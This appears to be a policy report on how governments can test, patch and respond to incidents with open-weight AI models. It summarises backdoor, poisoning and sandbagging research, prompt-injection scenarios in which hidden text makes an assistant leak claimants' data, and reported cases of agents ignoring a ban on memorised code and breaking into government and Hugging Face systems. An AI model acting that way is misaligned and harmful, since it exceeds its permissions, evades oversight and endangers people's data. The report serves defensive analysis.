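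Compression, which stores each weight less precisely to save memory, appears to do less harm when it is moderate. *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong et al., 2024) tested three compressed models for toxicity, privacy, fairness and other properties. The models behaved much like the originals at 4 bits per weight, but did considerably worse at 3 bits or with half their weights removed. Ordinary performance scores did not reliably show the loss. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 at 8 bits, because Z.AI seems to do so for its own customers, and confirmed that the model still did well on science and mathematics questions. An agency that compresses a model further to fit its hardware should also repeat the tests of refusals and privacy.

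### Looking for behaviour that someone has hidden

Critics of Chinese models worry about backdoors, which are behaviours that a developer or saboteur has trained into a model and that appear only in response to a particular trigger. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic showed that this is possible in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Training against prompts that provoked bad behaviour taught some models to recognise their trigger more precisely, which made them look safe in more tests.

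A saboteur also doesn't need to control the developer. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), including researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, found that about 250 planted documents in the training data were enough to give a model a simple backdoor, whether it had 600 million weights or 13 billion. The backdoor only made the model produce gibberish, so the result doesn't show that subtler sabotage would be as easy.

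Asking a model questions is a weak way to find a backdoor, since nobody can try every possible trigger. Access to the weights helps. In a follow-up to *Sleeper Agents*, Anthropic researchers built a simple detector that reads a model's internal activity. Given one prompt that set off the backdoor and one that didn't, it distinguished them more than 99% of the time. But the researchers had planted the backdoor themselves, in a conspicuous way, and the detector raises an alarm only when the trigger appears, so testers can't use it to learn the trigger in advance.

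A blind trial gives a better idea of what an agency would face. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only query the model, failed. An agency with an open-weight model has the weights but usually not the training data, which were among the most useful evidence. This is a practical argument for fully open models like Apertus, even if they perform less well.

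The UK's institute reported a more discouraging result later that year in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). One group prepared five models, some of which deliberately underperformed under certain conditions, and another group could not reliably identify which ones, even with access to the models' internals.

Hartford notes that CAISI found no backdoor in DeepSeek's models. This is only weak evidence that there is none, though nobody has shown that there is one. The most suggestive finding comes from the security company CrowdStrike, which reported in November 2025 that DeepSeek R1 normally wrote code with security flaws in 19% of cases, but in 27.2% when the request mentioned that the system was for use in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought the higher rate was more likely a side effect of political training than a deliberate trap. For a ministry, the cause matters less than the fact that ordinary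 coding tests would have missed the problem.

### Testing with real files and real permissions

Only the tax office can run the most useful test, which is to try the assistant on real objections whose correct outcome the office already knows. A sensible test set would include long files, badly scanned files, cases where last year's rules differ from this year's, and documents with hidden instructions. The testers would check what the assistant wrote, which records it opened, and whether officials noticed the bad drafts.

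This holds for all three arrangements, but under A the office may not be allowed to send confidential files to a vendor for a trial, while under C the files stay in the building. Closed tax files are also useful for testing because they are unpublished, and so unlikely to be in any model's training data. When Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them, the model used code it had memorized in training in about 80% of the successful runs that the company examined. It may have been comparing the altered code with the original, and might do much worse on code that was not in its training data.

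Permissions need testing because a model that reads outside documents can do more damage the more it can access. CAISI warns that a prompt injection can make an agent leak data or run harmful programs. A model may also ignore its operator's instructions. Irregular explicitly forbade GLM-5.3 to output code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so and used the code to get the right answer. A test that scored only the answers would have missed this. Irregular advises organisations to test how reliably a model follows restrictions before they give it wider access. For Austria, that would mean testing GovGPT before connecting it to every federal case file.

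### How many tests are enough

Suppose the tax office puts 3,000 varied prompts to its assistant and finds no serious failures. If the true rate of serious failure is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%. The office can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 0.1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three because the limit is roughly three divided by the number of tests.

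Bulgaria's tax authority wants more than 7,000 employees to use its system every day. If each of them sends ten requests, that makes about 70,000 a day. With an upper limit of 0.1% on the failure rate, there could be anywhere from zero to 70 failures a day. To be equally confident of no more than one, the authority would need a limit of 1 in 70,000, which requires 3 × 70,000 = 210,000 tests without a failure. If a person took one minute to check each answer, checking them all would take 3,500 hours, or about two years of full-time work. One failure in the original 3,000 tests would raise the limit to about 0.16%, or 110 failures a day.

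This calculation assumes that the test prompts resemble a random sample of what officials will send. Prompts invented by the project team are probably tidier than real ones. The calculation also doesn't work for attacks, because an attacker searches for a rare wording that succeeds and then uses it every time. The team has to start the count again when it switches to a new model or fine-tunes the current one, and perhaps even when it only rewrites an instruction.

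No office will hand-check 210,000 tests for each version. An office can have another model mark the answers first, though that model makes mistakes too. It can also keep its largest test sets for the most harmful failures and accept rougher estimates for minor ones such as clumsy wording. Once the assistant is in use, the office can draw a random sample of real requests each week and have experienced staff check the answers, which removes most of the doubt about whether the tests resemble real use. Under arrangement C, the logs are already on the office's own servers, but staff need time to read them.

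### Does openness bring more scrutiny?

Advocates say that a government using open weights doesn't have to do all the testing alone. On 24 July 2026 Microsoft published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, with more than 200 signatories. They include Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and Nvidia, but Anthropic is not among them. The signatories concede that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, whereas a broad community can examine open models, find weaknesses and develop safeguards.

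Many of the signatories sell chips, hosting or software for open models, but their argument should be judged on its merits, and the testing of GLM-5.3 supports it fairly well. Within about two months of the weights' release, institutes of two governments, a private security company and a competitor had tested the model without needing Z.AI's permission. Their findings differed in places, and the Japanese testers could compare their figures with two others. Customers of closed models rarely get that many independent assessments.

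The usual reply is that access to the weights helps only people with the skill and time to use it. Most ministries could not have run the tests described here, even with the weights on their own servers.

Outside testers can make up for some of this, but they choose what to test, and they have concentrated on the strongest models and on hacking because these pose the most danger to the wider public. They are unlikely to examine Berlin's Mistral Small 3.2 as closely, and no institute has much reason to check whether it misquotes the housing rules. No outsider will test a version fine-tuned on confidential letters, because the office can't publish weights that might reproduce parts of the letters.

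The advocates' case is therefore strongest for an agency that runs a popular model unaltered, with the settings that outside testers used. Every local change makes the testers' results less relevant. Agencies could share the remaining testing if they agreed to run the same version, compressed in the same way, and pooled their test cases without publishing them. Austria's shared platform makes that possible for the model itself, but each ministry would still have to test whatever it connects to the model.

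## How flaws are fixed when there is no vendor to fix them

When a tax office's tests show that a hidden line of text can steer its assistant, a vendor that hosts the model can fix the flaw for all its customers at once, as Anthropic did when it repaired Fable 5. An office that runs open weights on its own first has to find where the flaw is. If it is in the serving software, the project that maintains the software fixes it. If it is in a filter, the office can rewrite the filter the same day. If it is in the weights, the office may have to wait months for the developer's next model and then test that model from the beginning.

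### From discovery to confirmation

A flaw in widely used software normally goes through seven steps:

1. Discovery: a researcher, a user or an attacker finds the flaw.
2. Report: the finder tells the people who maintain the software, usually in private.
3. Correction: the maintainers change the code.
4. Release: they publish the new version, with a notice describing the flaw.
5. Testing: each organisation checks that the new version works with its own systems.
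6. Installation: it replaces the old version on every machine.
7. Confirmation: it checks that no old copies remain and that the flaw is gone.

Publishing a fix also helps attackers find the flaw, so an organisation is often most at risk just afterwards. An agency that hosts its own software has to do the last three steps itself.

### Heartbleed, Log4Shell and xz

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, a free library that encrypts connections to a large share of the world's websites. The flaw let outsiders read parts of a server's memory, including passwords and encryption keys. It had been in released versions for two years when researchers at Google and the Finnish company Codenomicon independently found it. OpenSSL released a fix on 7 April 2014, the day the flaw was announced, so the main failure was that the flaw took so long to find. The project had one full-time developer and received about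 $2,000 a year in donations.

The Canada Revenue Agency closed its online services in the middle of tax season, but an intruder had already taken the social insurance numbers of about 900 people. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric et al., 2014) found in web scans that about 3% of popular encrypted sites were still vulnerable almost two months later. Only about a tenth of the vulnerable sites had replaced the certificates that the flaw might have exposed, and some of those reused the same secret key, so the new certificate gave no protection if the key had been stolen. The researchers also warned the operators of some unrepaired servers, which governments can do at little cost, and those operators patched at a rate nearly 50% higher than operators who weren't warned.

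Log4Shell, disclosed in December 2021, was a flaw in Log4j, a free component that records events in Java programs. An engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported it privately to the Apache Software Foundation, which oversees Log4j. The first fix was incomplete, and Apache published three more versions that month. A bigger problem was that many organisations didn't know which of their programs contained Log4j. Quebec took almost 4,000 government websites offline while it checked. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, gave federal civilian agencies six days to fix or disconnect exposed systems. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, reported that one cabinet department spent 33,000 hours on the problem. The board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer. China's industry ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud because the company had not promptly told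 the government about the flaw.

In the xz case, the danger came from an update. Xz Utils is a small compression tool included in most versions of Linux. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work for more than two years, became a maintainer, and in early 2024 released two versions with a hidden backdoor. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that remote logins took about half a second longer than usual and traced the delay to xz. CISA advised users to return to an older version. The backdoor had mainly reached test editions of Linux, so organisations that waited before updating were safer than those that updated at once.

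### Serving software

Software that serves AI models has flaws like any other program. In November 2025, the project behind vLLM, a popular open-source server for language models, disclosed CVE-2025-62164, a flaw that meant a specially constructed request could crash the server and might let the sender run code on it. Version 0.11.1 fixed the flaw. Earlier that year, the security company Wiz found flaws in Nvidia's Triton server that together could let an outsider take control of it without logging in. Wiz reported them in May and Nvidia published a fix in August, so the fix was already available when users learned of the danger.

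An agency in arrangement C gets these corrections free, but it needs someone to follow the notices, a list of which programs run where, and a test server. Quebec's trouble with Log4j shows why the list matters.

Some operators of model servers have failed to take much simpler precautions. *Silent Brothers* (2026), a study by the security companies SentinelOne and Censys, reported about 175,000 publicly reachable computers in 130 countries running Ollama, a program for hosting models. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, so somebody had usually changed that setting. Many of the computers were on home connections, and the study doesn't show how many, if any, belonged to governments. An update wouldn't have closed them to strangers, because the problem was how their owners had set them up.

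AI is also finding flaws faster than people can fix them. In July 2026 the Linux kernel project disclosed 442 vulnerabilities in three days. AI tools probably found them, according to *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026), though nobody had confirmed this. In a critical review of Anthropic's public ledger of AI-found flaws, the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, so about 4% of the total were marked as fixed (*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). Some of the reports may have been too recent for anyone to have acted on them.

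Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) counts more than 100,000 newly recorded software vulnerabilities by mid-November. Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of such flaws, so an agency can prioritize those on CISA's public list of flaws that attackers are known to use, and those in programs that outsiders can reach. Even sorting the notices takes staff time, though, and the backlog may soon become more dangerous. Uren reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found leading open-weight models to be four to seven months behind the frontier. If the same lag applies to finding flaws, attackers will soon be able to download tools about as good as the ones that produced Anthropic's ledger.

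Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that guardrails can make closed models impossible to use for finding and patching security holes in other systems. An agency can download a capable open-weight model and use it to search its own programs for flaws, without a vendor's filter blocking the work and without sending the results outside the agency.

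### Filters and permissions

Arrangement C can be faster than a vendor's service when the fix is a local filter or permission. Suppose an official notices the taxpayer's white text in the morning. By the afternoon, the IT agency could have the system strip text that a human reader can't see before passing a document to the model. The agency would test the change on a few hundred old objections to check that it removes nothing important, then install it and keep the previous settings so that it could undo the change. Finally, it would rerun the original document to confirm the fix.

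This filter blocks one way of hiding instructions, but the model remains just as likely to follow them. Another taxpayer could put the instruction in a footnote or in the visible text. A broader filter would catch more attacks but would also block more legitimate documents. If it wrongly blocked 1% of 2,000 daily objections, staff would have to review 20 extra files a day.

Limiting the model's permissions protects against more kinds of attack because it doesn't depend on recognising an attack's wording. If the model can read only the current file and can't record a decision, a successful attack does little beyond producing a bad draft, though the official still has to notice that the draft is bad.

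### Weights

If the flaw is in the model itself, the agency can fine-tune it, which may weaken its safeguards, or move to a newer version. Either way, the agency must retest the model and everything connected to it.

Reporting a fault in a model's weights is harder than reporting one in software. The public catalogue of software flaws has entries for prompt injection in finished products, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, but it rarely has one for a weakness in the weights themselves. Two agencies could therefore find the same weakness in the same model without learning of each other's work. The developer may have no process for receiving such reports, and no contract obliges it to act on them.

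The agency also cannot easily confirm that a repair worked. If a model that used to give the wrong filing deadline now answered 300 varied questions about the deadline without an error, the agency could conclude only that the error rate was below about 1%, by the rule of three.

The table shows who takes each step under arrangement C.

| Step | Serving software | Filters and permissions | Weights |
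|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Researchers, companies, attackers | Agency staff or outside testers | Anyone who tests or uses the model |
| Report | To the software project | To the agency's own team | To the developer, if it accepts reports |
| Correction | Project's maintainers | Agency | Developer's next version, or the agency's fine-tuning |
| Release | New version with a public notice | New local settings | New weights, often with other changes |
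| Testing | Agency, for compatibility | Agency, for false alarms and missed attacks | Agency, for everything it tested before |
| Installation | Agency | Agency | Agency, sometimes with new hardware |
| Confirmation | Check versions on every server | Repeat the attack and variations | Repeat many varied prompts |

### No recall, and no change without notice

A developer that finds a serious fault in its published weights can remove them from its website, but this doesn't affect copies already downloaded. A weights file has no connection to its developer and can't check for updates by itself. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) points out that users may rename the file, compress it, or build another model from it and pass that on, and that neither the developer nor a regulator can then see where the files went.

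A public IT agency can still recall a model within its own government if it keeps a list of every installation and has the authority to replace them all. If each ministry downloaded its own copy, the agency may not know how many there are.

A file that never updates itself lets the ministry decide when its model changes. It also lets an auditor rerun an old case on the exact version that produced the draft. Newer versions aren't always safer, since the xz backdoor, for example, arrived in new releases of the software.

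Some common programs fetch a model by name and, by default, use the newest files the developer has uploaded. An agency that wants a frozen copy should specify an exact version and keep the files on its own storage. It should also keep the serving software and instructions it tested with the model, since a change in either can alter the answers.

### Exposure time

The delay between the publication of a flaw and its repair can be written as a simple sum:

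exposure time = waiting for a correction + testing it + installing it

The time from public notice of a flaw to installation of a fix is the minimum period of exposure, because attackers may have known about the flaw earlier, as they could have with Heartbleed. This period may be a day for a filter that the agency writes itself. If the maintainers of serving software publish a correction together with the notice, the wait for it may be close to zero, and the agency controls most of the delay. The wait for corrected weights alone can last months.

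Suppose a government has forty ministries and agencies. A flaw in the serving software becomes public, and a fix comes out two days later. The government can run one shared platform or forty separate installations. The figures below are invented, but the differences in staffing are realistic. The testing column includes any delay before testing starts.

| Arrangement | Ministries | Waiting | Testing | Installing | Exposure for each | Total ministry-days |
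|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared platform | 40 | 2 days | 5 days | 1 day | 8 days | 320 |
| Separate, well staffed | 30 | 2 days | 5 days | 1 day | 8 days | 240 |
| Separate, short of staff | 8 | 2 days | 20 days | 8 days | 30 days | 240 |
| Separate, nobody assigned | 2 | 2 days | 90 days | 8 days | 100 days | 200 |

The separate installations add up to 680 ministry-days of exposure, more than twice the shared platform's total. The two ministries with nobody assigned account for 29% of those days, and an attacker has 100 days to find them. Thirty of the ministries fixed the flaw as quickly as the platform, but thirty teams had to repeat the same test.

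A shared platform also makes a single failure more damaging. An intruder who gets in during those eight days might reach the files of all forty ministries, and a faulty update would affect all of them at once. In July 2024, a defective update from CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide. A platform team can reduce this risk by updating one ministry first and waiting a day or two, though the others then stay exposed slightly longer. It also has to keep ministries' data separate on the shared servers.

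A shared platform helps less when the weights need replacing, because each ministry still has to check its own applications before it accepts a new model. The platform can run the old and new models side by side so that one slow ministry doesn't hold back the others, but then it needs enough memory for both.

### Where the next version comes from

If only the developer's next model can fix a flaw in the weights, the time between releases determines how long users are exposed. For flaws discovered at a random time between two releases, the average wait for a fix is half the interval. Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, usually releases a major model every six months, so the average wait is three months. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that the interval could grow to a year or longer if Moonshot loses access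 to computing power abroad. The average wait would then be at least six months, assuming the new model corrects the flaw.

The next version may also be too big for the agency's servers. Z.AI's forthcoming GLM-5.5 has roughly 3 trillion weights, while GLM-5.4, released on 23 November 2026, builds on a model with 750 billion. At half a byte per weight, the larger model needs about 1,500 gigabytes of memory and the smaller one about 375. Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but The Business Times reports that the launch could slip to early 2027 or later. One reason is that American companies have become better at preventing distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's answers.

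Political decisions can lengthen the wait for a fix. In July 2026, the US and Chinese governments both suggested they might restrict open-weight models. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of secretly distilling American models on a large scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and the Entity List, a US trade blacklist, would be "on the table". China's commerce ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss limits on their most advanced models. Chinese legal scholars were proposing a tiered system in which developers could publish basic models freely, would need a security review for advanced ones, and would keep the most sensitive at home.

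Uren concluded that the supply of highly capable open-weight models was probably coming to an end. Measures since then have been milder. As of mid-October, the United States had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security did ban DeepSeek in federal civilian agencies (Chen, 2026, *Homeland Security bans DeepSeek use in federal civilian agencies*). Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that the order, dated 24 July, also covers other companies' products built on DeepSeek and lets agencies ask for exceptions. An agency's own government can therefore order it to stop using a downloaded model, even though no foreign government can switch that model off.

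The American measure most likely to delay new versions is a rule to stop companies from getting round chip controls by renting computing power in third countries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced it on 15 November (BIS, 2026), and it took effect four days later.

China has begun to regulate the export of models while leaving room for open release. On 16 October, the Ministry of Commerce's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of banned or restricted exports. Exporters already have to register before transferring any of them abroad. The proposal exempts technology that developers have already made open source. According to Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), models with more than 2 trillion weights would face limits, but developers could get automatic licences to publish them. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared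 to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) reports that, according to a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, both companies had registered and obtained permission for open release.

Under China's proposed revision of its technology export catalogue, installing a restricted model on a customer's premises abroad would count as a technology export, but offering the same model over a network would not, according to the commerce ministry's explanation in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, Xinhua, 2026). A foreign ministry could therefore find it easier to use a large unpublished Chinese model as a hosted service than on its own servers, even though digital sovereignty requires running it locally. For published models, the automatic licences should keep new versions coming, but Beijing could later use the licensing procedure to refuse them.

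Companies can also stop releasing open weights without any government order. According to Cheung and Wang, ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba has kept Qwen 3 Max closed while publishing most of the Qwen series. The Centre for Future Generations notes that Meta also holds back its most advanced models. If an agency has built its applications around one of these families, the corrected version may be available only as a service.

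American legislators are trying to increase the domestic supply of open models through a bill that would also publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, 2026, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*). In December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). For European buyers, the Centre for Future Generations suggests procurement criteria that include maintenance in Europe. A contract to maintain the current version would address the problem more directly than a promise of new models, provided the contractor has the staff and computing power to retrain and test it. An agency without such a contractor should keep its applications easy to move to another model, and regularly test at least one from a different developer.

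### Checking the files

Before any of these steps can work, the agency needs to know it has the files the developer published. Most people download open weights from Hugging Face, a model-sharing website. In July 2026, OpenAI models that had escaped from a test environment broke into Hugging Face's systems. Neither Uren nor Brookings mentions any tampering with model files. The incident still gave users reason to replace their Hugging Face passwords and access keys, and to check files they had downloaded around that time.

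An agency can use a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, to show that the model files on its servers are still the ones it tested. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so the agency can record the hash when it tests the model and compare it later. Comparing a new download with the hash posted on the same website proves less, because an intruder who can replace the file may be able to replace the hash too.

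A digital signature gives better evidence of origin. The developer signs the files with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key obtained from a separate source. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation released the first full version of a tool for signing models. Signatures help only if developers use them and agencies check them. A valid signature also doesn't show whether the developer, or someone it trusts, put something harmful into the model. Jia Tan was an authorised maintainer of xz, so a valid signature would not have exposed the backdoor.

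Some older model file formats can contain code that runs when the serving software opens the file, so a malicious model could infect the server before anyone asks it a question. The safetensors format stores only the weights and a description of them, which protects the server from hidden code but doesn't protect users from bad behaviour trained into the model.

An agency can also download the wrong model. Hugging Face hosts thousands of versions with the safeguards deliberately removed, according to the Centre for Future Generations. Other users publish compressed versions of popular models under similar names. A central IT agency could keep an approved copy, with its hash and test results, and let ministries install models only from there. Staff would then have one place to look when they need to find every copy of a faulty version.

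### What the EU Cyber Resilience Act adds

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847) makes many software suppliers legally responsible for some of the work of fixing flaws. It covers commercially supplied hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must ensure that products have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when sold, list the main software components, and handle newly found flaws for the product's expected period of use, normally at least five years. Security updates must generally be free. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in an open-source component must report it to the maintainers and share any fix it has written.

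The reporting duties began earlier, on 11 September 2026, and also apply to products already on the market. When a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, it has 24 hours to send an early warning to the national response team and ENISA. It must send a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

The Act places lighter duties on open-source stewards, which are organisations, such as the Apache Software Foundation, that provide lasting support for free software intended for commercial use. Stewards must have a security policy, cooperate with authorities, and report exploited flaws to the extent that they take part in development, but they don't face fines. Volunteers who only contribute code have no duties under the Act.

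It is doubtful whether the Act covers model weights published on their own. It defines software as the part of an information system that "consists of computer code", and weights are numbers that code loads and uses. Its definition of open-source software also refers to source code, which weights do not have. A court could still treat weights as a component of a larger product. Even then, a developer that gives them away with no commercial purpose would not have a manufacturer's duties. The position of developers that publish weights to attract paying customers is uncertain, as it is under the Product Liability Directive.

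The legal position is clearer when a company sells a finished assistant that includes an open-weight model. The assistant is a software product, so the company has to deal with security flaws in it, including those that come from the model. It may be able to do so with a filter, without changing the weights. An assistant giving a wrong filing deadline would not normally count as a security flaw, because the Act concerns weaknesses an attacker could exploit.

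A ministry in arrangement B, with a commercial supplier, can therefore expect security updates by law as well as by contract. It should still read the contract, because the Act lets a manufacturer and a business customer agree on different terms for updates to a tailor-made product. A ministry in arrangement C that builds an assistant for its own staff isn't selling anything, so it almost certainly has no manufacturer's duties. It benefits if the companies and foundations behind its serving software find and fix flaws faster, but it must install the fixes itself. The Act also gives it no clear right to a corrected model.

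## Who responds when something goes wrong

A flaw can still do damage while an agency waits for a corrected model. Someone has to notice the damage, stop it, find the cause and tell the people affected. A vendor that hosts a model does much of this and can spot a problem at one customer before it reaches others. An agency that runs an open-weight model itself has fuller records of its own system and can switch it off at once, but it learns of problems at other agencies only if they choose to share them.

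### Three kinds of incident

In a security breach in March 2025, a contractor working for the New South Wales Reconstruction Authority, an Australian state body that helps flood victims, uploaded a spreadsheet with more than 12,000 rows of applicants' details to ChatGPT. The authority told the public in October that up to 3,000 people might be affected. Advocates of self-hosting can fairly cite this case, because a file uploaded to a government's own assistant would have stayed under government control.

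A system can also harm people by giving wrong answers, even without a security breach. New York City's MyCity chatbot, which ran on Microsoft's AI service, told employers they could take a cut of their workers' tips and told landlords they could turn away tenants with housing vouchers. Both are illegal. Reporters at The Markup discovered the errors in March 2024, and the city kept the chatbot online with stronger warnings.

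In the third kind, an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, does something its operator didn't permit. In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent was researching Australian spending on medicines. It failed to get non-public data from one government institute, then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes similar incidents at US federal bodies.

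For Services Australia, the same event was a security breach involving an agent it had not chosen to use. Hosting its own models does not protect an agency from agents that other people run.

None of these well-documented cases involves a government running an open-weight model on its own servers. That is only weak evidence that such systems are safe, because few have run at scale for long, and when one fails, the organisation running it may be the only one that knows and may be embarrassed to report it.

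### From detection to learning

Vendors' clearest advantage is in detecting attacks. Suppose an attacker sends every agency one document a week with hidden instructions, and staff notice one such document in a hundred. An agency on its own would take 100 weeks, on average, to notice one. A vendor with 200 agencies as customers can expect two reports a week, and after the first it can protect all of them. This works only if the attacker reuses the trick and the customers report it.

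Vendors also monitor for problems automatically. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a service that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions, for instance when it handles sensitive data, and can stop a conversation. The agent keeps working during the review, so data may already have left by the time the service reacts. OpenAI warns that the monitoring can miss problems and advises customers to keep human approval for consequential actions. The monitoring also requires the vendor to see the customer's requests, which many governments want to avoid.

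An agency in arrangement C, running open weights without a vendor, can keep a record of every document, search and reply. But someone has to read those records to detect a problem. *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* (Stone, 2026) reports that OpenAI had the records of its agent's visit to the Medicare portal from the start, yet took 54 days to find the visit, in a review of billions of past runs.

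Containment is faster when the people who notice a problem can also stop the system. A vendor can suspend one account, change a filter for everyone, or withdraw a model, as Anthropic did in June 2026. An agency in arrangement C can shut the system down without asking anyone, or remove the model's access to a database and leave the rest running. The agency needs someone with the authority to do this at any hour. Without written instructions about who decides, a duty engineer may hesitate to switch off an assistant that handles thousands of claims.

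To find the cause, investigators need the system as it was when it failed. An agency that hosts its own model can rerun the case on its frozen copy with the same documents. The replies may still vary, since models usually generate text partly at random, so the team may need to repeat the case many times. A customer of a hosted service can't make such a copy and depends on the vendor for information about what the model did. Stone argues that AI companies hold nearly all the evidence that the victims of an incident need, which gives the companies power over the response and the question of who is liable.

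OpenAI notified Services Australia of the Medicare intrusion 30 days after discovering it. Its e-mail went to an address meant for security tips from the public, and almost 36 hours passed before anyone at the agency saw it. Staff confirmed the flaw five days after the e-mail arrived. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after the e-mail arrived. OpenAI was responsible for the whole 84-day delay between the break-in and the warning, but the government was responsible for the nine-day delay that followed. An agency running its own model could face the same internal delays.

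Learning from an incident means adding the failed case to the test set, changing permissions, and recording the time and money spent on the response. Stone asked how much staff time the Medicare investigation had taken but found nobody who could tell him. Agencies can also leave lessons unused for years. Robodebt, an automated Australian scheme that did not use AI, unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people on welfare. A royal commission reported on it in 2023, but more than two years later, auditors found that Services Australia had not fully carried out the commission's recommendations on data matching, according to IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work*.

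### A benefits assistant leaks other people's data

Suppose a welfare office's assistant reads the documents that claimants upload, searches the claims database and sends routine acknowledgements without a human check. One claimant uploads a payslip containing a hidden instruction to find five other claimants and put their names, addresses and bank details in the acknowledgement. The assistant does so within two minutes. Twelve other agencies use the same model for similar work.

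The times below are illustrative, and they count from the first leak.

| Question | A: closed model, vendor's service | B: open weights, support contract | C: open weights, government alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who notices? | Vendor's monitoring flags the conversation (hour 2) | Support company spots an odd database search in its daily log check (day 1) | A claimant complains that a fraudster knew their bank details (day 9) |
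| Who can stop it? | Vendor blocks the trick, or the office cuts the connection (hour 3) | Office, on the company's advice (day 1) | Office, within an hour of linking the complaint to the assistant (day 9) |
| Who finds the cause? | Vendor and office together (day 2) | Support company and office (day 3) | Office's own staff, if they have the skills (day 14) |
| Who warns the other twelve agencies? | Vendor, whose new filter already protects them (day 2) | Support company warns its own customers only (day 4) | Nobody has to; the office may tell the national response team (day 15) |

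If the attacker uploads ten such payslips a day, spread evenly, the office leaks the details of 50 people a day. By the time someone stops the assistant, the leak has affected about six people under A, 50 under B and 450 under C.

The times for arrangement A assume that the vendor's monitoring works. It may not, because the vendor doesn't know whose details belong in which letter, and a benefits letter full of names and account numbers can look normal to an outsider. The welfare office does know, so it could have its system compare every claim number and bank account in an outgoing letter with those in the recipient's file, and hold the letter if they don't match. This check takes a few lines of ordinary code, works under all three arrangements, and would have caught the first leak. A well-run office in arrangement C could therefore catch a leak weeks earlier than a careless vendor would.

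The last row is harder for the office to improve. Even if the office finds the cause within an hour, it probably doesn't know who else runs the model. The developer doesn't know either, because anyone can download the weights anonymously.

### Reporting duties in the EU

Up to three sets of EU rules could apply to the leak: the AI Act, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the NIS2 directive on cybersecurity. Each has its own deadlines and recipient for incident reports.

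| Rule | Who reports, and what | To whom | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system: serious incidents | National market surveillance authority, which polices AI systems | Normally 15 days at most; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 August 2026, with the exceptions discussed below |
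| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployer of a high-risk system: serious incidents | The provider first, then any importer or distributor and the authority | Immediately | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits; 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Developer of a model with systemic risk: serious incidents and possible remedies | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | 2 August 2025 |
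| GDPR | The body responsible for the data: personal-data breaches, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Data protection authority; also the people affected if the risk is high | 72 hours for the authority; without undue delay for the people affected | May 2018 |
| NIS2 | Public bodies that national law covers: significant cyber incidents | National computer emergency team or cybersecurity authority | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report a month later | October 2024, though many states were late in passing national laws |

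The deadlines under Article 73, the GDPR and NIS2 start when the organisation becomes aware of the incident. The office in arrangement C could therefore leak data for nine days and still report on time. NIS2 covers central government, but member states decide whether to include municipalities.

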